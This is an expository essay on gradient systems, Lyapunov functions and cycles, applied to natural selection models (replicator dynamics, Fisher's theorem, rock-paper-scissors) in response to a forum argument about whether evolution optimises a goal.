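# Potential functions, cycles and whether an adaptive process has a goal

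## What it means for a process to climb a scalar function

In an adaptive process, many small changes fit a system to its circumstances. The standard example is natural selection, in which types that leave more offspring become more common over generations. A more recent example is the training of an artificial neural network. The network's weights are the numbers that determine its output for each input, and an algorithm adjusts them many thousands of times. People commonly describe both processes in terms of goals, saying that selection "maximises fitness" and that training "minimises the loss", a number that measures how far the network's output falls short.

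A scalar function offers a more exact way to talk about a process's goal. It assigns a single number to every state the system could be in, as a map assigns a height to every place. If a process only ever moves uphill, or only ever downhill, the height is at least a candidate for what the process is "trying" to raise or lower. Some adaptive processes have such a function, but others can't because they run in cycles. For example, when three competing types are related like rock, paper and scissors, each can become more common in turn until the population is back where it began, whereas a path that always goes uphill can't return to its starting height. Some writers infer that a process that can run in cycles has no goal at all.

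### Fowler's argument

Stephen Fowler, a physics student who writes about AI safety, drew this inference in *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, a comment posted on the online forum LessWrong in 2023 or later. He was criticising a common habit among AI safety researchers of treating evolution as an example of optimisation and reasoning from it to artificial systems. *Risks from Learned Optimisation* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Fowler thought that evolution does not meet this definition, although Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimiser.

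He gave three reasons: evolution is not a system separate from the organisms it changes, nothing in nature contains an explicit representation of fitness, and evolution is not "conservative". Only the third reason concerns scalar functions.

The word "conservative" comes from physics, where a field of arrows is conservative if it is the gradient of some function, meaning that each arrow gives the direction and steepness of that function's slope. Fowler compares such a field to a mountain range, where a ball with a lot of friction rolls to a local low point and stops, and any two places can be compared by height. He contrasts this with the "Lazy River" at a theme park, a level, ring-shaped channel in which underwater fans keep the water moving clockwise. A ball in that channel circles for as long as the fans run. An observer at any one spot could pretend that the ball is rolling downhill,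 but for that to be true all the way round, the water would have to run down and arrive back at the top, as in one of M. C. Escher's impossible waterfalls. Fowler argues that evolution can behave like the river, and he cites the side-blotched lizard, whose throat colours shift in a repeating cycle. If evolution is not conservative, he writes, it "hence has no underlying goal it is optimising toward".

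That "hence" implies that a process has a goal only if there is a scalar function that it climbs or descends. This claim of necessity often comes with a claim of sufficiency, that having such a function is enough for having a goal. Fowler never asserts sufficiency, and the definition he borrows also requires search and explicit representation. Still, anyone who wants to conclude that training has a goal and evolution has none will need something close to sufficiency. If a falling loss does not give training a goal, then the presence of loops in one process and their absence in the other is a difference in geometry and possibly nothing more. A purposeful process that ran in loops would refute necessity. A ball rolling into a valley is already a problem for sufficiency, because it descends a scalar function but few people would say it wants to reach the bottom.

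Steven Byrnes, another contributor to the forum, replied to Fowler that the usual arguments from evolution to AI do not require evolution to be free of cycles. He asked whether AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, would count as an optimiser, given that its opponent changed at every step. Fowler answered that the example had made him much less confident. In his original comment, he had already called "evolution is not an optimiser" an intentionally provocative summary and said he preferred to say that the analogy needs care. His argument still deserves full consideration because it turns a vague question about goals into one that calculation can partly settle.

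### States, slopes and loops

The *state* of a process is the full list of numbers that determines what the process does next, such as the shares of each type in a population or the weights of a network. If two populations with identical shares could change differently because one is in a drought, then the state must include rainfall as well as the shares.

The *dynamics* is the rule that determines how the state changes, given the present state. If the state is two numbers, x and y, the rule consists of two formulas, which give the rates at which x and y change. For example, (−x, −y) means dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −y. One can picture the dynamics as a current, with an arrow at every point of the plane, and a path as the course of a ball floating on it. A rest point is a point where the arrow has length zero.

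Biologists speak of climbing towards higher fitness and engineers of descending towards lower loss. These descriptions differ only in sign, because a process that climbs W descends −W. Here, V always stands for a function that goes down, so for a process that climbs fitness, V is minus the fitness.

V is a *potential function* if every arrow points in the direction of steepest descent on V and has a length equal to the steepness at that point. In symbols, dx/dt = −∂V/∂x and dy/dt = −∂V/∂y, where ∂V/∂x is the slope of V in the x direction with y held fixed. A system that follows these equations is called a gradient system, which Fowler calls "conservative".

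A *Lyapunov function*, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, has to satisfy much less. V must never rise along any path, but the current may cross the slope at an angle, and as fast or as slowly as it likes. One can check this without working out a single path, because the rate at which V changes along a path is

dV/dt = (∂V/∂x)(dx/dt) + (∂V/∂y)(dy/dt),

and this only has to be zero or negative everywhere. As it stands the condition is too easy. A function equal to 5 at every state never rises, so every process whatever has a Lyapunov function of a useless sort. McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, separate the weak Lyapunov function, for which dV/dt is zero or negative, from the strong one, for which it is negative wherever the state is changing. *Strict* is another word for strong here: a strict Lyapunov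 function stands still only at rest points.

Every potential function is a strict Lyapunov function. Substituting the speeds of a gradient system into the formula gives dV/dt = −(∂V/∂x)² − (∂V/∂y)², which is negative unless both slopes are zero, in which case the process is at rest. But not every strict Lyapunov function is a potential function, and much of the trouble with Fowler's argument comes from this difference.

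A *cycle* is a path that leaves a state and later returns to it exactly. A process with a cycle cannot have a strict Lyapunov function V. Such a function falls whenever the process is not at a rest point, and a cycle contains no rest points, because a process that reached one would stay there. V would therefore fall all the way around the cycle. But V depends only on the state, so it must have the same value at the end of the cycle as at the start, which is a contradiction. For the same reason, the process cannot have a function that rises everywhere except at rest points. The argument also applies to processes that move in steps, such as generations or training updates, if V must be lower after every step that changes the state.

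A process that cycles cannot have a strict Lyapunov function, so it cannot have a potential function either, since potential functions are a special case of strict Lyapunov functions. *Adaptive Susceptibility and Heterogeneity in Contagion Models on Networks* (Pagliara and Leonard, 2019), a paper on the spread of epidemics, lists the absence of periodic solutions among the known properties of gradient systems. A process that cycles can still have a weak Lyapunov function, provided that the function stays constant around the cycle.

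### Three flows in the plane

The simplest case is the sink, (−x, −y). Each coordinate shrinks at a speed equal to its size, and every path runs straight to the origin. The function V = (x² + y²)/2, which is shaped like a round bowl, has slopes x and y. The flow is minus those slopes, so V is a potential function.

The rotation is (−y, x). At the point (1, 0) the arrow is (0, 1), straight up, and at (0, 1) it is (−1, 0), straight left. Every path except the rest point at the origin is a circle, which the ball completes in 2π (about 6.28) units of time. The squared distance from the origin, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so it is constant along every path. It is a weak Lyapunov function, and no strict one exists.

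Fowler's remark about Escher can be made exact here. The ball's angle, measured anticlockwise from the x axis, grows at a steady rate of 1, so minus the angle falls steadily and can serve as a height that the ball descends over any part of the circle. After a full turn, though, the ball is back in the same place and minus the angle is 2π lower, so it depends on the path travelled and is not a function of the state. A process can therefore follow a local slope without descending any function defined on the whole circle. Jon Garcia made the corresponding point about evolution in a reply to Fowler: a population in a slowly changing environment does follow the local slope of fitness, whatever happens over the longer run.

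Adding the sink and the rotation together gives the spiral, (−x−y, x−y). Now x² + y² changes at the rate

2x(−x−y) + 2y(x−y) = −2(x² + y²),

which is negative everywhere except at the origin. The squared distance is a strict Lyapunov function, and there are no cycles. Yet the ball goes round just as fast as it does in the rotation, one turn in every 6.28 units of time. If it starts at distance 1 from the origin, then after a full turn it lies in the same direction at a distance of about 0.002. It circles for ever and never comes back to where it was.

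### The symmetry test

There is a way to find out whether a potential function exists without having to guess it. Call the two components of the flow f and g. If f = −∂V/∂x, then the slope of f in the y direction is minus the second derivative of V, taken first in x and then in y. If g = −∂V/∂y, then the slope of g in the x direction is minus the same second derivative, taken in the opposite order. For a smooth function the order makes no difference. So in any gradient system

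∂f/∂y = ∂g/∂x,

and when the state has more than two numbers the same equality must hold for every pair of them. The table of all these partial derivatives, with a row for each component of the flow and a column for each coordinate, is the *Jacobian*. A gradient system has a Jacobian that is symmetric about its diagonal. In the plane, the difference ∂g/∂x − ∂f/∂y is the curl, and Fowler states the same condition when he says that a conservative field has zero curl everywhere.

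| Flow | Rows of the Jacobian | Symmetric? | x² + y² along a path | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink (−x, −y) | (−1, 0) and (0, −1) | Yes | Falls | None |
| Rotation (−y, x) | (0, −1) and (1, 0) | No | Constant | Every path off the origin |
| Spiral (−x−y, x−y) | (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | No | Falls | None |

The rotation and the spiral both have a curl of 2 at every point, so neither is a gradient, and the curl alone cannot distinguish them. Yet the rotation consists entirely of cycles and the spiral has none, which shows that a flow can fail to be a gradient without going in circles.

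Passing the test guarantees a potential function only if the space of states has no hole in it. Fowler's ring-shaped river has such a hole, because it runs round an island. Dividing the rotation by x² + y², so that the water moves more slowly further out, and removing the origin gives a flow whose Jacobian is symmetric at every remaining point. Its curl is zero, yet a ball still circles the origin. Population shares and network weights form spaces without holes, so passing the test does guarantee a potential function there.

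A process can also fail the test merely because of the units chosen. The flow (−2x−y, −x−2y) is steepest descent on V = x² + xy + y², and both off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian are −1. If we measure x in units half the size, so that u = 2x, the same flow becomes (−2u−2y, −u/2−2y), and the off-diagonal entries become −2 and −1/2. The process has not changed, but it is no longer steepest descent in the new coordinates, because the steepest direction depends on how a step in one coordinate is weighed against a step in the other. V still falls along every path in either set of units.

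McLachlan and colleagues showed more generally that any dynamics with a strict Lyapunov function V can be written as a matrix times the gradient of V, under mild technical conditions and away from the points where V is flat. The matrix always gives the motion some downhill component, and this remains true under every smooth change of coordinates. For the spiral, with V = x² + y², the matrix has the rows (−½, −½) and (½, −½). The diagonal entries produce the descent, and the other two produce the sideways drift.

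However, no choice of units turns the spiral into a gradient system. Pagliara and Leonard note that near a rest point a gradient system has only real eigenvalues. Eigenvalues, which are computed from the Jacobian, give the rates at which small displacements grow or shrink, and a complex pair means that a displacement also turns. Changing the units doesn't change the eigenvalues at a rest point. The flow in the last example has −1 and −3 in either set of units, whereas the spiral has −1 + i and −1 − i. The spiral's turning is therefore not a result of the choice of units, but it doesn't undermine the claim that the process is getting somewhere.

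### Which of the two Fowler needs

"Evolution is not conservative" is thus a weaker statement than it sounds. It would be true if evolution were like the spiral, yet a process that closes in on one point from anywhere in the plane is clearly heading somewhere. Fowler's ball on the mountainside raises the same problem. He has to give it very high friction, because with ordinary friction the state must include the ball's velocity as well as its position, and in general the Jacobian is then no longer symmetric. McLachlan and colleagues work through this example and show that the energy falls at a rate equal to the friction times the square of the velocity. The energy is therefore only a weak Lyapunov function, since the velocity is momentarily zero at the top of each swing. In a valley the ball still settles at the bottom after swinging back and forth. If the lack of a potential function ruled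 out a goal, lowering the friction would remove the ball's goal even though the ball still settled in the same place.

Fowler's reasoning depends on the ordering of states. He wants to be able to say whether any point is higher than, lower than or level with any other, and that the ball gets lower over time. A strict Lyapunov function is enough for both. His reasons therefore support the version of the necessity claim in which a process has a goal only if it has a strict Lyapunov function. To show that evolution has no goal in this sense, he has to show that it contains a cycle, because an asymmetric Jacobian is not enough. He does offer a cycle, in the lizards, so his argument is better than the word "conservative" makes it look.

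In the discussion under his comment, Fowler said the crux for him was that the target evolution appears to be moving towards depends on the state. But the direction of motion depends on the state in nearly every process, including the sink. In the spiral, the direction of motion is everywhere 45 degrees away from the direction of the point where the process ends up. Dependence on the state is a problem for the ordering only if no fixed ranking of the states agrees with every move. A cycle shows that no such ranking exists, but the fact that organisms are part of one another's environment does not show this by itself.

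Cycles are also hard to establish from measurements. McLachlan and colleagues give the example of the flow (−y − x³, x − y³), on which x² + y² changes at the rate −2(x⁴ + y⁴) and so falls along every path. Close to the origin the cubic terms are tiny and the motion is very nearly a rotation. At a distance of 0.1 the squared distance drops by about nine per cent in one turn, and at a distance of 0.01 by less than a tenth of one per cent. Nobody with noisy measurements of a few turns could distinguish that motion from a closed loop, even though the process has a strict Lyapunov function and is approaching a rest point.

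A process can also appear to cycle because we measure only part of its state. If we add a third variable z to the rotation and let it fall at a constant speed, the flow becomes (−y, x, −1). The path is a circle when we plot only x and y, but a corkscrew in the full state. No state ever recurs, and z is a strict Lyapunov function. Fowler's description of creatures "evolving, losing then re-evolving the same structures" likewise covers only part of their state. A lineage that loses and regains a trait may have changed in many other ways, and a population whose throat colours return to their old proportions may differ from before in size, in other genes, or in what its predators have learned. In a mathematical model whose state consists only of the shares of the types, nothing is left unmeasured, and we can calculate whether the path closes.

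## Natural selection with fixed fitnesses, and with two competing types

The simplest model of this kind is a very large population of types that breed true, with no mutation. Let Pᵢ be the number of individuals of type i, and suppose that each type grows in proportion to its numbers, so that dPᵢ/dt = fᵢPᵢ. The growth rate fᵢ is the type's fitness. Selection concerns shares rather than numbers, so let xᵢ be the share of type i in the population. The proportional growth rate of a share is the growth rate of the type minus that of the whole population, and the whole population grows at the mean fitness, f̄ = Σxᵢfᵢ, where Σ means a sum over all the types. As the mathematician John Baez shows in *Information Theory in Population Dynamics* (2022), the shares then obey the *replicator equation*:

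dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A type becomes more common if its fitness is above the mean and rarer if it is below. According to *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003), Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation into game theory in 1978, although versions had appeared earlier in population genetics and chemistry. A type that is absent stays absent, so selection in this model only changes the shares of types already present. Raising every type's fitness by the same amount has no effect on how the shares change, because only differences from the mean enter the equation.

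### Fixed fitnesses

Suppose first that each fᵢ is a constant. Mean fitness then changes only because the shares do:

df̄/dt = Σfᵢ(dxᵢ/dt) = Σxᵢfᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) = Σxᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)².

The last step holds because the share-weighted deviations from the mean add up to zero. The result is the variance in fitness, which measures how widely the types differ. For three types with fitnesses 1, 2 and 3 in equal shares, the mean is 2 and the variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3, so mean fitness initially rises at a rate of 2/3. After one unit of time, the shares are about 9, 24 and 67 per cent. The mean has reached 2.58 but is rising at a rate of only 0.42, because the population has become more uniform. Eventually almost the whole population is of the third type, and the mean approaches 3.

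The variance is never negative, and it is zero only when all the types present are equally fit, in which case their frequencies do not change. The negative of the mean fitness is therefore a strict Lyapunov function, so this kind of selection cannot cycle.

Whether mean fitness is also a potential function depends on how one measures distance. If the same three types have shares of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, mean fitness is 1.11, and the shares change at the rates −0.099, +0.080 and +0.019. The second type gains four times as fast as the third, although the third is fitter, because there are nine times as many of the second to reproduce. Selection therefore increases mean fitness, but not in the direction of steepest ascent in the ordinary sense, which would replace the first type with the third and leave the second's share unchanged.

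Shahshahani removed the angle in 1979 by changing the measure of distance. In his geometry a small change in the shares has the squared length Σ(dxᵢ)²/xᵢ, so a change in the share of a type at 1 per cent adds fifty times as much to the squared length as the same change in a type at 50 per cent. The step that raises mean fitness most for its length then has components proportional to xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), as in the replicator equation. Biologists call this kind of flow a *Shahshahani gradient*. Statisticians use the same formula to measure how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart, so the choice of distance is not arbitrary. Mean fitness rises under either measure, and the choice affects only whether selection takes the steepest route.

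### One gene with two copies

Most animals don't breed true, because they carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two at random. A *locus* is a gene's place on a chromosome, and *alleles* are the versions of the gene that can occupy it. Suppose that only one locus matters, mating is random, and each pair of alleles gives an animal a fixed chance of survival. The replicator equation then holds for the alleles' shares, where an allele's fitness is the average fitness of the animals that carry it.

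An allele's average fitness varies with the allele shares, because a common allele is often paired with another copy of itself. The flow is still a Shahshahani gradient, as Sigmund (1987) explains in *Game Dynamics, Mixed Strategies and Gradient Systems*, and the function it climbs is half the mean fitness. Geneticists call this Kimura's maximum principle. It holds because two alleles in the same body share its fitness, so their pairing affects both equally. Game theorists call a game with this property a partnership game, and Hofbauer and Sigmund give half the mean payoff as the potential for all such games.

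Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard example. One copy of the sickle allele protects against malaria, while two copies cause the disease. With made-up fitnesses of 0.8 for no copies, 1 for one copy and 0 for two, the mean fitness is 0.8 + 0.4x − 1.2x², where x is the share of the sickle allele. The mean peaks at x = 1/6, where selection stops changing x. It is then 0.83, the highest value these alleles can produce under random mating, though one newborn in 36 has a fitness of zero and 25 in 36 have no protection.

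According to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, mean fitness reliably rises in one-locus models if mating is random, fitness does not depend on frequency and types differ only in survival. He adds that the result fails if any of these conditions is relaxed. For example, couples may differ in fertility, and *Stable long period cycling and complex dynamics in a single locus* shows that such differences can make allele shares at one locus cycle when an allele's effect also depends on which parent it came from.

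### When fitness depends on who else is there

Under frequency-dependent selection, the fᵢ are no longer constant, and mean fitness can fall even with only two types and no genetics. The prisoner's dilemma is the usual example. Individuals meet at random in pairs, and each cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

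If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator's average payoff is 3x and a defector's is 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. The defector is ahead by 1 + x whatever the mixture, so the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x),

and the cooperators die out. Mean fitness is x(3x) + (1 − x)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 3x − x², which increases with x all the way from 0 to 1. As the defectors spread it therefore falls without interruption, from nearly 3 to 1.

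Selection in this game still has a potential function, because with two types the state is a single number, and every continuous flow dx/dt = g(x) on a line has a potential function. Let V(x) be minus the integral of g from 0 to x. The slope of V is then −g(x), so dx/dt equals minus the slope, as the definition requires. The flow also passes the symmetry test from the previous section, since its Jacobian has only one entry. In the prisoner's dilemma, V is x²/2 − x⁴/4, which falls from 1/4 to 0 as the share of cooperators, x, falls from 1 to 0. With Shahshahani's distance, the potential is x + x²/2. Both functions rank the states in the same order as the share of cooperators does.

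The result requires a line whose ends do not meet, such as the range of a type's share from 0 to 1. It does not apply to Fowler's ring-shaped river, which is also one-dimensional but joins up with itself. The result also requires continuous time, because a population that changes in steps can jump over a rest point and then jump back.

Selection between two types therefore always has a function to climb, whatever the payoffs. This is awkward for the view that climbing a function is sufficient for having a goal. Every competition between two types would then have a goal, just because the population's possible states lie on a line. In the prisoner's dilemma, that goal would be the elimination of cooperators, which accurately describes where the population is going but explains nothing about it.

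In general, we can't tell from the dynamics alone whether selection raises mean fitness. Suppose that anyone who meets a defector, whether cooperator or defector, gets 4 more than before. A cooperator now averages 4 − x and a defector always gets 5. The defector's lead is still 1 + x, so the shares follow exactly the same path as in the original game. But mean fitness is now 5 − x − x², which rises from 3 to 5 as the defectors take over. An observer who recorded only the shares in the two populations couldn't tell in which one mean fitness was rising and in which it was falling.

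The Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith devised to study animal fights, ends in a mixture. Two animals contest a resource worth v. Hawks fight until one of them is injured, at a cost c greater than v, while doves retreat from hawks and split the resource with other doves. (The usual letters are V and C, but V already stands for a potential function.) Against a hawk, a hawk gets (v − c)/2 on average and a dove gets 0. Against a dove, a hawk gets v and a dove v/2. If the share of hawks is x, a hawk's advantage over a dove works out at (v − cx)/2, and

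dx/dt = x(1 − x)(v − cx)/2.

Hawks spread when their share x is below v/c and decline when it is above, so their share settles at v/c. Mean fitness is (v − cx²)/2, which is highest when there are no hawks. With v = 2 and c = 4, a few hawks arriving among doves will spread until they make up half the population, and mean fitness drops from 1 to 0.5. If a few doves arrive among hawks instead, they also spread to one half, and mean fitness rises from −1 to 0.5. Because selection can move mean fitness either way, neither mean fitness nor its negative is even a weak Lyapunov function. Selection does reduce the squared distance from the equilibrium, (x − v/c)², from both sides, and Sigmund's potential for the game is a multiple of this distance squared.

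Sigmund treats the ratio of sons to daughters in the same way. Every child has one father and one mother, so if a share m of a generation is male, a male's average number of children is proportional to 1/m, and a female's to 1/(1 − m). Parents who produce more of the rarer sex therefore have more grandchildren. Mean fitness, however, is m(1/m) + (1 − m)/(1 − m) = 2 for every m, so selection cannot increase it. Selection still moves the population to equal numbers of males and females, and Sigmund shows that the product m(1 − m) rises at the greatest possible rate in Shahshahani's geometry. This holds with any number of types of parent, each with its own ratio of sons to daughters. The state then consists of many numbers, but a potential function still exists because each type's fitness depends on the other types only through m.

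### Two loci and recombination

Mean fitness can also fall without frequency dependence, when every genotype has a fixed fitness but two loci are involved.

When an animal makes eggs or sperm, *recombination* shuffles the genes it received from its two parents. Suppose that one locus has the alleles A and a, another has B and b, and A works well with B and a with b. The genotypes AABB, AaBb and aabb have a fitness of 1, and all the others have a fitness of 0.9. If half of the eggs and sperm that form a population carry AB and half carry ab, every animal has one of the three good genotypes, and mean fitness is 1. But half of the animals are AaBb, and if the loci are on different chromosomes, half of the eggs and sperm these animals make will carry the mismatched pairs Ab or aB. In the next generation, each allele is as common as before, but 26 out of 64 animals have one of the poorer genotypes,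 and mean fitness falls to 0.96.

No selection occurs in this first step, because all the parents were equally fit. In the more serious examples, selection acts throughout. Birch cites Moran's 1964 two-locus model, in which mean fitness decreases over time and the population comes to rest far from any peak. Moran concluded that the idea of an adaptive landscape, with populations climbing towards peaks of mean fitness, was mistaken. According to Birch, the difficulty arises because selection acts on how well an allele's current bearers are doing, while their offspring will carry the allele in new combinations.

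Cycles can also occur. Hastings (1981), in *Stable cycling in discrete-time genetic models*, searched numerically for cycles in models with two loci, two alleles at each, separate generations and constant fitnesses. He found fitnesses at which a steady state becomes unstable and gives way to a small stable cycle. He concluded that a biologist who sees an allele steadily becoming more common may be seeing part of a cycle. Akin (1982), in *Cycling in Simple Genetic Systems*, also found stable limit cycles, which nearby paths approach. He attributed them to the interaction of recombination with selection, since his model contains no frequency dependence.

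The state in such a model is the shares of the four combinations AB, Ab, aB and ab, and it returns exactly to its earlier values. By the argument of the previous section, neither mean fitness nor any other function can be a strict Lyapunov function for it. Frequency dependence is therefore not necessary for a cycle. It is not sufficient either, because two types in continuous time never cycle, whatever form the frequency dependence takes. If Fowler is right that a process with a cycle has no goal, then this process has none, even though no individual's fitness depends on the others.

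Without recombination, combinations of alleles behave like alleles at a single locus, and selection alone still increases mean fitness. In that sense, the cycle comes from selection and recombination together. But the organisms that biologists want to explain came from both processes, so the relevant question is whether the combined process has a goal.

### Fisher's theorem

R. A. Fisher announced in 1930, as the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", that the rate of increase in fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variance that comes from alleles acting separately. Because a variance can't be negative, many readers took this famous theorem to mean that selection always raises mean fitness, which would rule all of this out. Fisher himself objected to that reading, and Birch notes that Fisher had constructed an example in which mean fitness falls.

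George Price proposed a solution in 1972, and Warren Ewens later brought it into mainstream genetics. On their reading, the theorem is exactly true but covers only part of the change in mean fitness. Each allele has an *average effect*, which is roughly how much fitness would change if a randomly chosen individual were given one more copy. The theorem gives the change in mean fitness that the new allele shares would cause if all the average effects stayed the same. But the average effects often change as the shares do.

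We can divide the change in mean fitness similarly in the prisoner's dilemma, with types in place of alleles. At x = 1/2 a cooperator gets 1.5 and a defector 3, so the variance in fitness is 0.5625. This is how fast mean fitness would rise if both payoffs stayed fixed while the defectors spread. But both payoffs fall as cooperators become rarer, which contributes −1.3125. The total is −0.75, so mean fitness falls even though the part covered by the theorem is positive.

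Some biologists, including Steven Frank and Alan Grafen, attribute only the positive part to natural selection. If they are right, selection always pushes mean fitness upwards, and something else is responsible whenever it falls. Birch disagrees because selection itself often causes the changes in average effects. It certainly does in the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs drop only because selection has removed cooperators. The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested the more careful wording that the positive part is due to selection acting in a constant environment, where a gene's environment includes the other genes in the population. Birch replies that in cases like the prisoner's dilemma selection cannot act in a constant environment, since it changes the environment by acting. Birch seems right on this point, because Okasha's wording describes a process that would raise mean fitness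 if it did not also change the environment.

Baez offers a different theorem as the one "Fisher should have stated". The squared speed of the population equals the variance in fitness, if speed is measured in Shahshahani's geometry (Baez uses its statistical name, the Fisher information metric). This remains true when fitnesses depend on frequency. In the example above, the shares change at a rate of 0.375, so the squared speed is 0.375²/0.25 = 0.5625, which equals the variance. The variance thus measures how fast selection is changing the population, but not whether the change is an improvement.

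### Four senses of maximisation

Biologists who study behaviour still assume that selection maximises fitness, and they use the assumption successfully. Birch thinks they and the geneticists are often talking about different things. He distinguishes claims about a population's equilibria from claims about how it changes, and claims about its mean fitness from claims about what each organism does.

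| | Where the population rests | How the population moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | It is stable exactly where its mean fitness is at a maximum (MAX-A) | Selection reliably raises its mean fitness (MAX-B) |
| Individual fitness | It is stable exactly where every organism has the fittest feasible traits (MAX-C) | Selection reliably moves it towards such a state (MAX-D) |

Birch argues in *Fitness maximization* that none of these claims entails any of the others, and the examples above support this. In the sickle-cell case, both claims about mean fitness hold, but both claims about individuals fail because most people lack the protective combination when selection stops. The reverse is true in the prisoner's dilemma, where mean fitness falls to its minimum, but each defector does the best it can given what the others do, and selection moves steadily towards everyone defecting.

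Of the four claims, only MAX-B specifies a function that selection always increases, and the geneticists' counterexamples mainly target MAX-B and MAX-A. The claims about individuals concern whether each organism's traits are a best response to its circumstances, and Okasha bases an account of adaptation on this idea. These claims can be true even when no population-level function always increases under selection.

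Peter Hammerstein has argued that sickle-cell equilibria are temporary. A mutation may eventually arise that protects against malaria without causing anaemia, and the population will then evolve until it reaches a state that no feasible mutant can invade. Birch accepts that this rescues a long-run version of MAX-C, but only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the right mutations occur, and theory can't guarantee either. He suggests that biologists should treat maximisation as a working assumption that has produced many good hypotheses, and should look for the particular conditions under which it holds.

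### When evolution optimises anything

Selection might maximise something other than mean fitness. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, worked out when selection maximises any quantity at all. They consider a long series of new types, each of which either fails or replaces the resident type. The fitness of a type with strategy X is its growth rate in an environment E, where E includes everything outside the individual that affects it. The residents largely determine E, for example by eating the food and attracting predators.

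An optimisation principle exists if and only if one can give every strategy a score ψ(X) and every environment a score φ(E) such that a type grows when ψ(X) + φ(E) is positive and shrinks when it is negative. This condition is sufficient because the two scores add up to zero when a resident type's numbers are steady, so a newcomer grows exactly when its own score is higher than the resident's. Each replacement therefore raises the resident's score, and the series can never return to an earlier type.

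Competition for a single food meets the condition. Each type needs some minimum level of food to maintain its numbers, and residents eat the supply down to their own minimum. A new type can increase only if it needs less, so selection keeps lowering the food level. That level is therefore a potential function for the process, although no individual benefits from the resulting scarcity.

Biologists most often assume that selection maximises the growth rate r or the average number of offspring in a lifetime, R₀. Metz and colleagues show that this requires still stricter conditions. Selection simply maximises r only if growth rates rank the types in the same order in every environment, and the condition for R₀ is similar. If one type does better when food is scarce and another when predators are common, the order will change with the environment. If the types are intransitive, as in rock-paper-scissors,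 no scores ψ can exist, because each type would need a higher score than the one it beats. In a review of this and related work in ecology, Rohr and Loeuille (2022) write that evolution only rarely optimises populations and ecosystems.

The failure of these conditions doesn't imply that selection adapts organisms poorly. Kaznatcheev (2020), in *Evolution is exponentially more powerful with frequency-dependent selection*, compares two models of evolution on a landscape with one highest peak and exponentially many lower ones. He proves that populations that can only replace a type with a fitter one do not find the highest peak in any reasonable time. If short bursts of frequency-dependent selection let less fit types spread, the population can move from one lower peak to the next, and it reaches the highest one in a number of steps that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. The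 proof covers one specially constructed landscape, so it doesn't show that real populations do this.

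## Rock-paper-scissors in the replicator equation

With two types, the state of the population is a point on a line, and selection in continuous time always has a potential function. With three types, the state is a point in a triangle, where paths can form cycles. The standard example is rock-paper-scissors. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so the relation is intransitive. Individuals meet at random in pairs. The winner gets a, the loser gets −b, and both get 0 in a tie, where a and b are positive. If a = b, one player gains exactly what the other loses, so the game is zero-sum.

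Let x, y and z be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. A rock player meets scissors with probability z and paper with probability y, so its fitness is az − by. Similarly, paper's fitness is ax − bz and scissors' is ay − bx. Every meeting between different types has one winner and one loser, so mean fitness is (a − b)(xy + yz + zx).

### The product of the shares

We can find out where the population goes without solving the equations, by following the product xyz. It is zero when a type is missing and reaches its maximum, 1/27, when the three types are equally common. In the replicator equation the logarithm of a share grows at the type's fitness minus the mean, so the logarithm of the product grows at the sum of the three fitnesses minus three times the mean. The fitnesses add up to (a − b)(x + y + z), which is just a − b. Therefore

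d/dt log(xyz) = (a − b)(1 − 3(xy + yz + zx)).

The last bracket equals half of (x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)², so it is positive everywhere except at the equal mix. The product xyz therefore rises if a is larger than b and falls if a is smaller. For example, at shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, xy + yz + zx is 0.31, the bracket is 0.07, and log(xyz) changes at the rate 0.07(a − b).

If a exceeds b, the product xyz keeps rising and the population spirals in to the equal mix. *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (Mobilia, 2009) gives the eigenvalues at the equal mix for a = 1. For any a and b they are (b − a)/6 ± i(a + b)/(2√3). With a = 2 and b = 1, each turn of the spiral near the equal mix takes about 7.3 units of time and reduces the distance to it by 70 per cent. Mean fitness is highest at the equal mix, but it sometimes falls on the way there. At shares of 0.3,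 0.5 and 0.2, for example, it is falling slightly while xyz is rising.

If a = b, the product xyz never changes, so the population stays on a curve of constant xyz. This curve is a closed loop around the equal mix with no rest point on it, so the population returns exactly to where it started. Starting from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each type's share swings between about 18 and 52 per cent. Mean fitness is zero throughout. With a = b = 1, the three fitnesses at that starting point are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, and their variance is 0.04. On the Price-Ewens reading of Fisher's theorem, the change in shares therefore raises mean fitness at a rate of 0.04, and the change in everyone's opponents lowers it at the same rate.

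If b exceeds a, the product falls and the population spirals outwards. It passes close to each corner of the triangle in turn, so that rock has almost the whole population, then paper, then scissors. The limit, which Hofbauer and Sigmund call a heteroclinic cycle, consists of the three corners and the edges that join them. Each round takes longer than the last because, near the rock corner, paper grows at the rate a while scissors shrinks at the rate b. If paper takes time T to take over, scissors becomes so rare in that time that it then needs time (b/a)T to take over from paper. With a = 1 and b = 2, each stay near a corner lasts twice as long as the one before, and each round lasts eight times as long as the last. The long-run averages of the shares never settle either, whereas in the other two regimes they are one third for each type.

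| | a > b | a = b | b > a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Spirals in to the equal mix | Closed loop | Spirals out in ever slower rounds |
| Product xyz | Rises | Constant | Falls |
| Mean fitness | Positive, with dips on the way up | Always zero | Negative |
| Strict Lyapunov function | −log(xyz) | None | log(xyz) |
| Potential function | None | None | None |

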